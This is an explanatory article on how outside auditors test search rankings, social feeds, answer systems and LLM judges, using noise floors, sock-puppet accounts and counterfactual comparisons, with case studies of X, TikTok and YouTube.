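# External audits of AI systems that rate, rank or filter information

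## What an outside audit of an information-judging system tests

In an external audit of an information-judging system, people who neither built nor run the system work out how it sorts good information from bad. These systems determine what information reaches people and in what order. The companies that own them rarely let outsiders look inside, so auditors mostly work with the systems' inputs and outputs.

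A search ranking orders results by how well they answer a query. An early example is SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and travel agents later used to book flights on most airlines. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount in *Auditing Algorithms* how American's employees, after learning that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, chose sorting criteria that matched the traits of American's own flights.

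A feed picks and orders posts for one person. The For You feed on the social network X takes posts from accounts the person follows and from the rest of the platform. According to the documentation X publishes with its code, a model predicts how likely the person is to engage with each post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that the version X released in January 2026 ranks everything this way, without hand-written features.

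A moderation filter makes a cruder judgement. It scans new comments for spam or abuse and either lets them through or removes them. An AI answer system picks sources and then writes from them. Reddit Answers, a search feature on the discussion site Reddit, retrieves posts and comments from across the site and turns them into a single reply with quotations and links. An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares texts. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three such models score machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

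Of these systems, only the LLM judge shows its user a score, but the others also judge quality. X orders posts by a score that its users don't see, and a filter amounts to a score with a cut-off. Choosing sources also amounts to scoring them. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, three times each, and compared the comments it used with those it passed over in the same threads. The typical chosen comment had outscored 91% of its thread in users' votes, while the typical comment passed over had outscored 45%. A one-standard-deviation rise in formality raised a comment's odds of selection by 49%, and the same rise in the language of personal experience lowered them by 21%. Reddit presents the feature as a way to find "human perspectives", but the paper describes it as "another layer of ranking".

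### When a judgement is misaligned

A misaligned quality judgement is a rating, ranking or filtering decision that systematically departs from the system's intended standard because it follows something else.

An invented example will help here. A news app ranks articles, and its owner promises readers that the most reliable reporting comes first. To train the ranker, engineers asked readers how far they trusted each article. But readers tend to trust a confident voice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people judge AI explanations, cites a line of earlier work in which confident wording raised trust even in wrong answers. The ranker could therefore learn to lift articles full of phrases like "it is clear that" above articles full of "it appears that", whatever the sourcing behind them. In a simplified form, its hidden score would be:

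score = a × reliability + b × confident tone + chance

If the ranker works as its owner promises, *a* is large and *b* is zero. In the misaligned ranker, *b* is well above zero. Outside auditors cannot read the formula, so they try to learn about *b* from the rankings alone.

An audit has to distinguish systematic error from random error. A ranker might put a carefully sourced article below a poorly sourced one on Monday and above it on Tuesday, with nothing changed in between. That is a defect, but it has no consistent direction, so it averages out over many articles, while the effect of tone does not. The pattern has to hold across articles because a ranker can also make the same odd mistake about one article every time. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, a later survey with the same title as the 2014 paper, define an audit partly by this feature, since its findings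 are about the system as a whole and appear only in aggregate.

A difference over standards is harder to separate. The app's owner might measure reliability by how often an outlet has had to correct its stories, while the auditor counts named sources in each article. The two measures will disagree about plenty of articles even if *b* is exactly zero. A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. As *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts, the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, meaning that a given score carries the same meaning in every group. An auditing program confirmed both claims. The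 data could not settle which standard the tool ought to meet, and an auditor who does not name the standard in advance will face the same problem. Similarly, if X's feed is judged by predicted engagement, it may be working as designed even when it is full of outrage. It is misaligned only by some other standard that X has promised to meet or that the law imposes.

Reporters with solid evidence may well hedge less. If so, confident wording is some evidence of reliability, and a ranker that uses it will often be right. The ranker will tend to make mistakes on careful articles that hedge and baseless articles that sound confident. An audit that samples only typical articles could miss these mistakes.

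The definition does not refer to intent. American Airlines' president told the US Congress that the company built SABRE to favor its own flights in the display, whereas the engineers of the hypothetical news ranker meant well. An auditor could not detect that difference from the rankings alone.

### Three comparisons open to an outsider

An outsider who wants to learn about *b* needs something to compare the output with.

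One option is to compare the system's judgments with a reference standard, an independent measure of quality. For the news ranker, that could be fact-checkers' grades for several hundred articles. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) used a complete census of a city's venues to check AI recommendations of restaurants, cafes and bars. With the census and follow-up web checks, the auditors could count errors that a user would struggle to spot. In one wave of queries, 93 recommendations were for venues that had closed, while only 10 mentions, or 0.08% of the valid ones, were probably invented. This kind of comparison depends on a sound reference. If the fact-checkers also favor a confident tone, their grades will hide that fault in the ranker.

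An auditor can also change an input and check how the system's output changes. Rewriting an article in a more confident tone, with the same facts and sources, should not change its rank. Removing its sources should lower it. For either test, the auditor doesn't have to grade the original article, but people do have to agree on what ought to affect the rank. Auditors can vary users in the same way. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that play invented users on a platform. Each variant of a user differs from the original in one attribute that the platform can see. For example, one variant of a man in Arizona aged 30 to 49 lives in Texas, another is over 65, and a third is a woman.

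Auditors can also compare what one person receives with what others receive, or with a simple baseline such as a chronological feed. This can show that a feed gives certain kinds of posts extra exposure, or that two readers get different news. It cannot show which reader got better news, so judging quality requires a separate standard.

### How much the auditor can see

These comparisons all need only black-box access, a term from software testing for the ability to choose inputs and observe outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual scale. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible next words. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it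 computes on the way to an output) and the ability to train it further. The paper also introduced outside-the-box access, which is information about how a system was built and is run, such as documentation, training data, source code and internal test results.

With black-box access to the news ranker, an auditor can submit articles and see where it ranks them. With grey-box access, the auditor might see the score behind each rank. With white-box access, the auditor could search inside the model for a signal that tracks tone. Outside-the-box access might answer the question fastest, since a training manual would show that the engineers had used readers' trust ratings. This kind of access is also independent of the others, because a person can have a complete copy of a model and know nothing about its training data.

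Usage of "grey-box" varies, so readers need to check what a report means by it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the term to investigators who have logs, operators' standing instructions to the model and the document stores it searches, but no access to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information and white-box access with comprehensive information.

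An auditor's level of access depends largely on who the auditor is. In Vadlamani and colleagues' classification, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users have black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most third-party assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly available products. Researchers dispute whether these sources are enough for a diagnosis, but they provide most of the evidence on ranking and rating systems.

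### From housing tests to algorithm audits

Outsiders tested hidden decision-making long before they tested algorithms. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the practice to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers surveyed discrimination in their own communities. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large field tests in which people posed as home-seekers, and the results influenced federal policy. Two human testers always differ in more than race, however, and from the 1990s onwards researchers increasingly used written applications from invented people, whose every trait they could set. In the best-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four invented résumés each. Metaxa and colleagues report that applicants with white-sounding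 names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

In 2012 the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched Google for her own name and found an ad with the headline "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?", though she had no arrest record. She then collected the ads shown for more than 2,000 real names and found that they were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names. She could not determine the cause from her data. Advertisers might have targeted those names, or Google's system might have learned which wording drew more clicks.

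Sandvig and colleagues gave the new field its vocabulary in 2014 by sorting possible audits into five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. They doubted this would go far, because behaviour often depends on the data as much as on the code.
- In a noninvasive user audit, volunteers report or share what a platform shows them. This disturbs nothing, but with no controlled change it is hard to say what caused a difference.
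- In a scraping audit, a program sends repeated queries and records the results. The 2014 version included queries no real user would make; later audits usually try to record what a user would see.
- In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users. The researcher controls every trait, at the price of feeding false data into the platform.
- In a crowdsourced audit, hired or volunteer humans take the place of the programs. Sandvig and his co-authors thought this the most promising design, partly for legal reasons.

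The older terms for types of audit are still in use. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, divides the field's behavioural studies into sock-puppet and crowdsourced ones, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists six methods for regulators. The aim of audits has changed more than the terms. A housing test estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, without focusing on any one of them, while an algorithm audit usually examines one company. Vecchione and colleagues observe that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, even if it involves only observation. Drawing on the older work, they also caution that a résumé test covers a single moment in hiring and misses the interview, and that an audit of a ranking likewise covers one stage of how information reaches people.

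### The noise floor

If an auditor sends a system the same input twice, the output may differ. The noise floor is how much the output changes when nothing relevant has changed, and an auditor who has not measured it cannot interpret any difference between outputs. Suppose an article rises three places in the news ranker after being rewritten in a more confident tone. If the original article often moves three places between submissions, the rise is not evidence that tone affects ranking.

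The classic procedure comes from Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, who collected their data in 2012 and 2013. They wanted to know how far Google and Bing tailored results to the person searching. Results can also differ because the index has just changed, because two data centres hold slightly different copies of it, or because the company is running an experiment on some of its users. So they ran searches at the same moment, sent them to the same server address and, since one Google search could colour the next for about ten minutes, waited eleven minutes between queries. Then they added a duplicate: two fresh accounts, identical in every respect. Any difference between the twins had to be noise. Their measure of personalisation was a subtraction:

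personalisation = (how often a real user's results differ from a fresh account's) − (how often two fresh accounts' results differ)

This difference came to 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. The figures are now old, but the same subtraction applies to every design.

Random variation between identical queries matters more than it used to. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap between two lists, is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of ten that share five items score 5/15, or 0.33. In a pilot test by Hannák and colleagues, identical Google searches averaged 0.998. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, sent identical consumer questions in German to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Mode up to ten times and compared the sources cited in runs less than a day apart. Average overlap ranged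 from 0.32 to 0.43 across four product areas. Overlap from one day to the next was about the same, so most of the variation came from chance within the systems rather than changes on the web. *Invisible to the Machine* found the same pattern over two weeks.

The noise floor also varies within a single system. For Reddit Answers, Goyal and colleagues found a median overlap in sources of 0.60 for questions drawn from large communities and 0.43 for questions from small ones. An auditor who measured noise only on questions from large communities would underestimate it for small ones and mistake some of it for a finding.

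LLM judges also give inconsistent verdicts. One of the models that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of chatbot comparisons. A common remedy is to set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero, but this does not always work. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge at temperature zero still changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, and in a separate case an estimated effect went from +23.3 percentage points to −9.3 between supposedly identical repetitions. A consistent judge is also not necessarily a good one, since a ranker that always rewards confident tone has a noise floor of zero. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that switching off the randomness slightly lowered agreement with human labels, while taking the majority verdict of three random runs raised it.

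The noise an auditor measures depends on what the auditor allows to vary. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reran tests on three models at temperature zero and found that scores typically moved by about one percentage point or less, but irrelevant changes to the input moved them further. An auditor who rewrites an article to change its tone therefore needs to know how much an irrelevant rewrite moves the ranking, because rerunning the same article would underestimate the noise.

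The designs below differ in what the auditor holds in hand, and each needs a floor of its own.

| Design | What the auditor controls | What the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sock puppet | An account's visible traits and behaviour | Differences between what matched accounts receive |
| Scraping audit | The queries, their timing and their location | Which sources appear, how high and how often |
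| Counterfactual perturbation | One feature of an input | The change in score or rank beyond the noise floor |
| Planted flaw | The kind and severity of a known defect | How often the defect lowers the rating |
| Comparison with experts or labelled data | The items and the reference standard | The rate and direction of disagreement |
| Annotator panel | The items and the people who judge them | Whether the system departs from people more than they depart from one another |

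## Sock-puppet accounts on feeds and recommenders

A personalised feed exists only for the account that receives it, so an auditor needs an account, or at least a browser profile, to examine one. A sock-puppet account serves the same purpose as the testers who posed as home-seekers in the old housing tests. But a landlord met each tester only once, while a feed changes with everything its user does, including looking at it, which causes most of the method's complications.

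### How a puppet audit works

An audit starts with accounts that the platform cannot link to one another. If two puppets share cookies or a phone's advertising identifier, one puppet's history can affect the other's feed. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, ran each YouTube puppet only once, in an isolated browser. On TikTok, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, reset the app and the advertising identifier for each experiment and denied the app access to the phone's contacts. Platforms usually forbid fake accounts in their terms of service and try to catch them, so auditors tend to lose some accounts during an audit.

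The puppet then needs a history, because a recommender has very little data on a new account. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) built histories from follows on Twitter (now X) in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*. Each of their 20 accounts began by following one candidate for the US Senate in 2022. Twice a day it followed six more accounts, either ones retweeted by accounts it already followed or ones Twitter suggested. On video platforms, the history consists mostly of watched videos. Some of Escher and colleagues' puppets watched ten videos, for about five minutes each, before collecting any recommendations.

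An auditor needs to check that an account's viewing history has produced the intended personalization. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) wanted TikTok to treat one group of accounts as left-leaning and another as right-leaning. In a pilot, their accounts passively watched large numbers of partisan videos but did not get clearly partisan feeds. So they had each account search for five partisan channels by name and watch ten videos from each, every day for three days. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommended videos were political and its own side's videos outnumbered the other side's. Of 20 accounts, 17 passed, four of them after extra training. On average, the left-leaning accounts received 45% left-leaning and 5% right-leaning videos, and the right-leaning accounts received 41% right-leaning and 6% left-leaning. If Yan and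 Wu had kept the pilot's method and skipped this check, they could have mistaken failed training for even-handedness on TikTok's part.

Collecting the recommendations can also change them, because TikTok plays a video as soon as it loads and uses watch time as one of the signals behind the feed. Yan and Wu therefore requested the feed from TikTok's servers, noted the first ten video identifiers and cut the connection before the account could register a view. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar method that works inside the mobile app. Other auditors let their puppets react to what they see, because they want to measure how user and recommender influence each other over time.

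People or software must then score the items. Escher and colleagues paid students in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, to label the languages in 10,741 videos by hand, with two people on each video and a third to break ties. No publicly available model could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz. Larger audits mostly use a classifier.

The last step is comparison, and it starts with twins. Yan and Wu showed the same 65 election videos to 22 accounts: nine left-leaning, eight right-leaning and five with no history. For each video that makes 231 pairs of comment lists, of which 74 come from accounts in the same group and supply the noise floor. To compare two groups, they ranked the pairs from most alike to least alike and calculated:

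R = (mean rank of between-group pairs − mean rank of within-group pairs) ÷ (N(N − 1)/4)

Here N is the number of accounts in the two groups. R is 1 if every between-group pair differs more than every within-group pair, and about 0 if between-group pairs differ no more than within-group pairs. All the accounts saw nearly the same top ten comments. For the order of those comments, R was near zero on a typical video but above 0.25 on more than a quarter of the videos. TikTok seems to have reordered comments by political leaning on some videos but not on most.

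Twins show that two feeds differ, but not which of them departs from an unranked feed. For that an auditor needs a baseline, usually a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Amplification is then a ratio:

amplification = (share of posts of one kind in the ranked feed ÷ share in the chronological feed − 1) × 100%

The measure comes from an experiment on real users that Twitter's own researchers published in 2022. A sock-puppet account can open both feeds, so it serves as its own control.

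### Who a user is and what a user does

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform treats older people differently. One puppet gives its age as 25 and watches music videos, and another gives its age as 60 and watches the news. Their feeds will differ, but the auditor cannot tell whether age or viewing habits caused the difference. Audits with real volunteers have the same problem, since older and younger people behave differently.

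In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues write down what the auditor is really after. Let S be the signals a platform can see, such as a declared age. Let π be the user's policy, meaning the rule by which the user reacts to any given post. Let Y be an outcome over the whole run, such as the share of toxic posts. The target is:

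Δ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

In words, this is the difference in the expected outcome when the same behaviour goes with different visible signals. Most audits estimate something else:

E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]

In this second expression, the policy changes along with the signal. A script for a "conservative" puppet typically sets both its profile and its clicks, so identity and behaviour are confounded in ordinary puppets, just as they are in people.

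Two accounts with the same policy π can still behave differently. If the platform shows the supposedly older account angrier posts, that account will react to them as π specifies, and its reactions will influence what the platform shows it next. The expectation averages over all possible histories, so Δ includes this feedback as well as the platform's first response.

To hold the policy fixed, Morosini and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, make the decisions. For every post, the model received a description of an invented person and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. All accounts of one persona used the same description, whatever their profiles displayed. So when a persona in his thirties or forties had an account with the birth date of someone over 65, that account still behaved like the younger man. The birth date gave X the age, the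 display name suggested a gender, and the internet address indicated a US state. Outsiders cannot verify whether X infers gender from names.

### What the accounts saw on X

The study was designed to use 1,120 accounts, 80 for each of 14 personas drawn from US census data and the Pew Research Center's typology of American political groups. Each persona's accounts were split equally among four conditions: an unchanged profile, a different location, a different age or a different gender. Verification failures at sign-up reduced the number that went live to 826. These accounts browsed X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November, and recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts. Each account was scheduled to spend four sessions a day of about ten minutes on the ranked For You feed and four on the chronological Following feed. The results are two years old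 and predate the ranking system that X published in January 2026.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
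| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

*The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

These are relative changes. Toxic posts have the largest increase in the column for all accounts, but their share of the feed rose from about 3.9% to about 5.4%, and the confidence interval for the relative change runs from +14.4% to +69.7%. Political posts had a smaller relative increase but a larger absolute one, from 38% of the feed to about 43%.

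Right-leaning posts gained about equally among left-leaning and right-leaning personas. If X were simply giving people what they agree with, those gains would have been mainly among right-leaning personas. Left-leaning posts lost ground among right-leaning personas and did not gain among left-leaning ones. Only left-leaning personas were shown an excess of toxic posts.

The agents' behaviour may be one reason for that last result. They opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw, liked 6% and followed an author 13 times in the whole study. Few people use X this way. If a left-leaning agent opened the replies under an outrageous post to see the reaction, X may have treated that as interest and shown it more such posts. The comparison between the two feeds would still be valid for these accounts, but the size of the effect might differ for accounts that behave differently. Morosini and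 colleagues acknowledge that the model's habits may have affected the levels of amplification.

The length of the audit also affected its results. On the first day, left-leaning posts were 21.7% less common in the For You feed than in the Following feed, a statistically significant difference. Over the first week, they were 6.2% less common, and the difference was no longer significant. Amplification of polarising posts fell from 48% to 33% over the same period. An auditor who stopped after a day would have reported that X suppressed left-leaning posts for everyone.

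Morosini and colleagues tested whether changing a single profile signal altered the gap between the two feeds. Averaged over all personas, it had little effect. Of 18 estimates (three signals and six kinds of post), two were statistically significant at the 5% level. An older declared age increased the excess of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced the excess of polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

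Within single personas, 26 of 252 separate estimates passed the 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about 13. For each of the six kinds of post, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. Since the averages were close to zero, the same change probably pushed some personas' feeds one way and others the opposite way. An audit that reported only the averages would have missed this. But the 826 accounts were spread over 56 combinations of persona and condition, about 15 accounts each, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. It is decent evidence that X responded to profile signals in some way, but weak evidence about how it treated any particular kind of person.

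### Changing the history instead of the profile

Other auditors keep the account's profile the same and vary its past activity. This method is well suited to testing whether a recommender responds properly to its user.

Kaplan and colleagues investigated whether TikTok's "Not interested" button works. Feeds change over time even if nobody presses the button, so comparing one account's feed before and after a press would not isolate the button's effect. The ideal test would split one account in two and press the button on only one copy. The researchers approximated this by cloning accounts. The TikTok app sends messages to TikTok's servers reporting what an account watches. The researchers recorded those messages, rewrote them to appear to come from a new account, and resent them. The new account then had the old one's viewing history without having played a video.

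To check the method, the researchers made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and fetched the next 200 recommendations for each. The share of cooking videos in the clones' recommendations was statistically indistinguishable from the original's and far above that of three blank accounts.

The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and betting each reached 44.5% of the feed and fitness reached 38%. For accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two topics 1.5% each. The clones then took over, starting with a test on cooking. Clones that kept watching cooking videos got 30.5% cooking videos, clones that skipped them got 16%, and clones that marked them "Not interested"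 got 4.75%, which was not significantly different from the blank accounts. The button worked even though those clones watched each cooking video before marking it. Over 15 further runs on all three topics, it reduced videos on the topic more than skipping did in ten runs and made no detectable difference in five.

In the last phase, some clones went back to watching the topic while their twins kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if the returning clone received significantly more of the topic than its twin. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not interested". Whether a relapse is a fault depends on what the platform says the button does. A person who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them, but someone trying to give up gambling would want the rejection to hold. For betting, relapses occurred in two of five runs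 after skipping and one of five after "Not interested".

During fieldwork in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, researchers found parents who believed that YouTube was steering their children from Kyrgyz towards Russian, and 70 of the 74 videos the researchers saw children watch were in Russian. Escher and colleagues, some of whom had done that fieldwork, later built four kinds of puppet, which watched ten children's or ten adults' videos in either Kyrgyz or Russian. Each puppet then took eight random steps through YouTube, following a recommendation or returning to the homepage, and recorded the top six recommendations at each step. The team completed between 41 and 47 runs of each kind, on machines in Kyrgyzstan.

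Puppets that had watched Russian children's videos continued to receive mostly Russian ones, and those that had watched Kyrgyz adults' videos continued to receive mostly Kyrgyz ones. But the puppet that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos was at first recommended mainly Kyrgyz videos, and by the eighth step both English videos and videos without words outnumbered them. By then it was receiving less Kyrgyz than a new user with no history. Some of this decline probably came from the random steps, since a child who preferred Kyrgyz would keep choosing it. But the other puppets also moved at random and still received mostly videos in their original language, so the random steps don't fully explain the difference. When a puppet watched Kyrgyz adults' videos and then Kyrgyz children's videos, as if a parent had handed a child their phone, Kyrgyz stayed ahead of Russian and English at every step.

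The team ran puppets with no history, 232 in Bishkek and 232 in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian, and found no significant difference between the two places in the share of either language on the homepage. Search results also favoured Russian when the search word was spelled the same in both languages, such as "Minecraft". For these words, the odds of a Russian result were nearly five times those of a Kyrgyz one.

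An account's history can also include activity outside the platform. Google collects data on visits to other websites through the tracking tools that many of them install. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, sent puppets to read 20 news articles a day for five days and collected their YouTube homepages before and after. Some groups read outlets of one political leaning, one group read articles that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation, and a control group read nothing. They ran the experiment in both Chrome, which allows tracking by default, and Brave, which blocks it, since any effect caused by tracking should disappear in Brave.

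Chouaki and colleagues' preliminary results, from 100 puppets and about 51,000 recommendations, fit that prediction. The recommended videos moved closer to a set of known false claims in Chrome but not in Brave. The shift in Chrome was tiny, 0.0134 in cosine similarity (a measure of how alike two texts are, with a maximum of 1), and they give no margin of error. Similarity to a false claim is also a weak measure of misinformation, because a video that debunks the claim resembles it too. Reading the news might simply have led YouTube to recommend more political videos, both true and false. The experiment gives some reason to think that browsing outside YouTube affects its recommendations, but it doesn't yet show that the recommendations got worse.

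### From amplification to misjudgement

Even a reliable audit finding that a feed amplifies toxic or unreliable posts does not prove that the system misjudges quality, because the amplification could have several other causes.

A feed like X's, which ranks posts by predicted engagement, may simply be meeting its target. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a related objection to sock-puppet audits: recommenders reflect preferences learned from users in the aggregate, so an auditor who has not controlled for user behaviour cannot say that the algorithm itself amplifies anything. Duskin and colleagues addressed this by having their accounts only follow people, which isolates how the recommender responds to a social network alone. This method shows what the algorithm causes, but not whether users wanted the result.

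An auditor could call a feed misaligned if it departs from what users say they want. Milli and colleagues collected both feeds from real Twitter users. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reports that they found more emotional posts and more attacks on political opponents in the ranked feed, which was not necessarily what users said they preferred. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the same work, that the ranker amplifies divisive content users say they do not want. If that is right, the ranker departs from users' stated preferences even while it predicts their clicks well. The TikTok audit has a firmer standard than most, because TikTok itself offers the "Not interested" button as a way to control the feed. A feed that ignored the button would fail by the company's own standard, but in most runs the feed responded to it.

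For You could also contain more toxicity because the strangers' posts it adds are more toxic on average than those from followed accounts, even if toxicity has no effect on the ranking. Morosini and colleagues note that their ratio captures the whole effect of switching feeds and does not isolate the ranking. X's recommendations also influenced their baseline, since the agents chose whom to follow from a page of accounts that X suggested. To isolate the ranker's effect, an auditor would have to see the candidate posts it did not select, which X does not show to outsiders.

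Duskin and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with links to unreliable websites. Their 18 usable accounts collected about 90,000 tweets around the 2022 midterm elections. For accounts with left-leaning networks, such links made up 0.7% of tweets in the chronological feed and 0.1% in the ranked feed, but their share of all links rose from 3.8% to 9.0%. The ranking therefore looks better by the first measure and worse by the second. Both measures are correct, because the ranked feed showed these accounts only 157 links of any kind, against 2,412 in the chronological feed, and unreliable links fell by a smaller proportion than the rest. Accounts with politically mixed networks showed the same pattern. For accounts with right-leaning networks, unreliable links fell from 5.8% to 0.7% of tweets, while their share of all links barely changed.

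Twitter's ranked feed showed users fewer links to unreliable sources than the chronological feed did. But the share of links that were unreliable, which is a better measure of whether Twitter could tell good sources from bad, was no lower in the ranked feed and was higher for two groups. This comparison rests on little data, since the left-leaning accounts' ranked feeds contained only 14 unreliable links. Accounts with right-leaning networks saw posts about false or unsupported election rumours in 28% of ranked sessions, against 14% of chronological ones. This was the clearest decline in quality, and an audit that counted only links would have missed it.

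Escher and colleagues considered whether YouTube lacks Kyrgyz videos for children, but a shortage seems unlikely. Two channels alone hold more than 1,300 hours of them, enough to fill the Kyrgyz child's recommendations many times over. Escher and colleagues also point out that English is the most common language of uploads, yet new users in Bishkek saw more Russian and Kyrgyz than English. Russian children's videos may still be far more numerous or more popular than Kyrgyz ones, and the paper lists both as possible mechanisms. Either would mean that the recommendations result from popularity rather than any judgement about language. The parents' complaint would still stand, because a child who watches only Kyrgyz cartoons is showing a preference about as clearly as YouTube allows.

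Errors in the classifier can make amplification look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose 4% of posts in a chronological feed and 6% in a ranked feed are toxic, a true amplification of 50%. A classifier that catches 80% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will report 5.1% and 6.7%, an amplification of about 30%. Error rates that are the same in both feeds therefore tend to understate amplification. Error rates that differ between the feeds can make amplification appear where none exists. If 4% of posts are toxic in both feeds, but the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts in the chronological feed and 4% in the ranked one, the auditor will measure an amplification of about 38%. This could easily happen, because a ranked feed brings in posts from strangers who discuss different topics and use different slang.

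Some audits also use the classifier to control what the sock puppet does. Kaplan and colleagues used ChatGPT to identify videos about cooking, and it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos that human raters recognised. The puppets skipped those videos, which gave TikTok the opposite of the intended signal.

An auditor can test whether a classifier's errors differ between feeds by checking it against a hand-labelled sample from each, but the samples have to be large when the content is rare. Morosini and colleagues checked their labels for political and polarising posts against 200 hand-labelled posts. If that sample resembled the Following feed, it held about 13 left-leaning posts, too few to tell whether the classifier made similar errors on both feeds. For toxicity, they relied on an off-the-shelf classifier, which produced the largest amplification figure in their study.

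## Whether fake-account findings hold for real users and over time

A sock-puppet audit shows how a platform treated a few fake users for a few days or weeks. Most readers want to know how a platform such as TikTok treats its users in general. Generalizing from the audit relies on two doubtful assumptions: that the platform will keep behaving the same way, and that real people behave roughly as the puppets did.

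### Repeating the TikTok audits

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tested whether findings last by repeating earlier audits of TikTok's For You feed. They mainly followed two, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), and borrowed measures from a study by Mousavi and colleagues of the reasons TikTok gives for its recommendations. In those two audits, following a creator did the most to personalise a feed, and watching a video did about as much as liking one.

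The repetition took about nine person-months over five months. The link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code no longer worked, and Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts. Some of the original puppets had followed a sports event held that year, so the team had to choose new interests, such as cooking, gaming and pets. TikTok changed its page structure several times during the work. It banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit.

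In each scenario, two new accounts used TikTok's website at the same time. The control account only watched videos. The personalised account differed in one way: it liked certain videos, followed some creators, watched some videos for longer or connected from another country. Each account went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart, in January and February 2025.

One scenario used two identical accounts to measure the noise floor. The hashtags (topic labels that creators attach) on the videos they were shown overlapped by only 10% on average, measured by Jaccard index, whereas Boeker and Urman had reported 35% between feeds. An auditor who reused the older noise floor in 2025 would have concluded that almost every feed was personalised.

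### How the choice of measure changed the answer

Mosnar and colleagues concluded that watching had become the strongest signal, ahead of following. Liking mattered only when an account liked videos on consistent topics. The earlier audits had found that watching more than 75% of a video added little, but in 2025 accounts that played videos four times got much more personalised feeds. TikTok may have changed its recommender, but the earlier result could also come from a flaw in the method, because some fake accounts watched a smaller share of each video on their chosen topics than of other videos.

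The conclusion about watching depends on how the auditor measures personalisation. A feed tends to move from popular videos to niche ones as it adapts to its user, so a steeper fall in play counts should indicate more personalisation. The table compares the play counts of the last 125 videos with those of the first 125.

| What the personalised account did | Control account | Personalised account |
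|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | −18% | −67% |
| Liked videos on set topics or by set creators | −66% | −64% |
| Watched random videos for longer | −38% | −2% |
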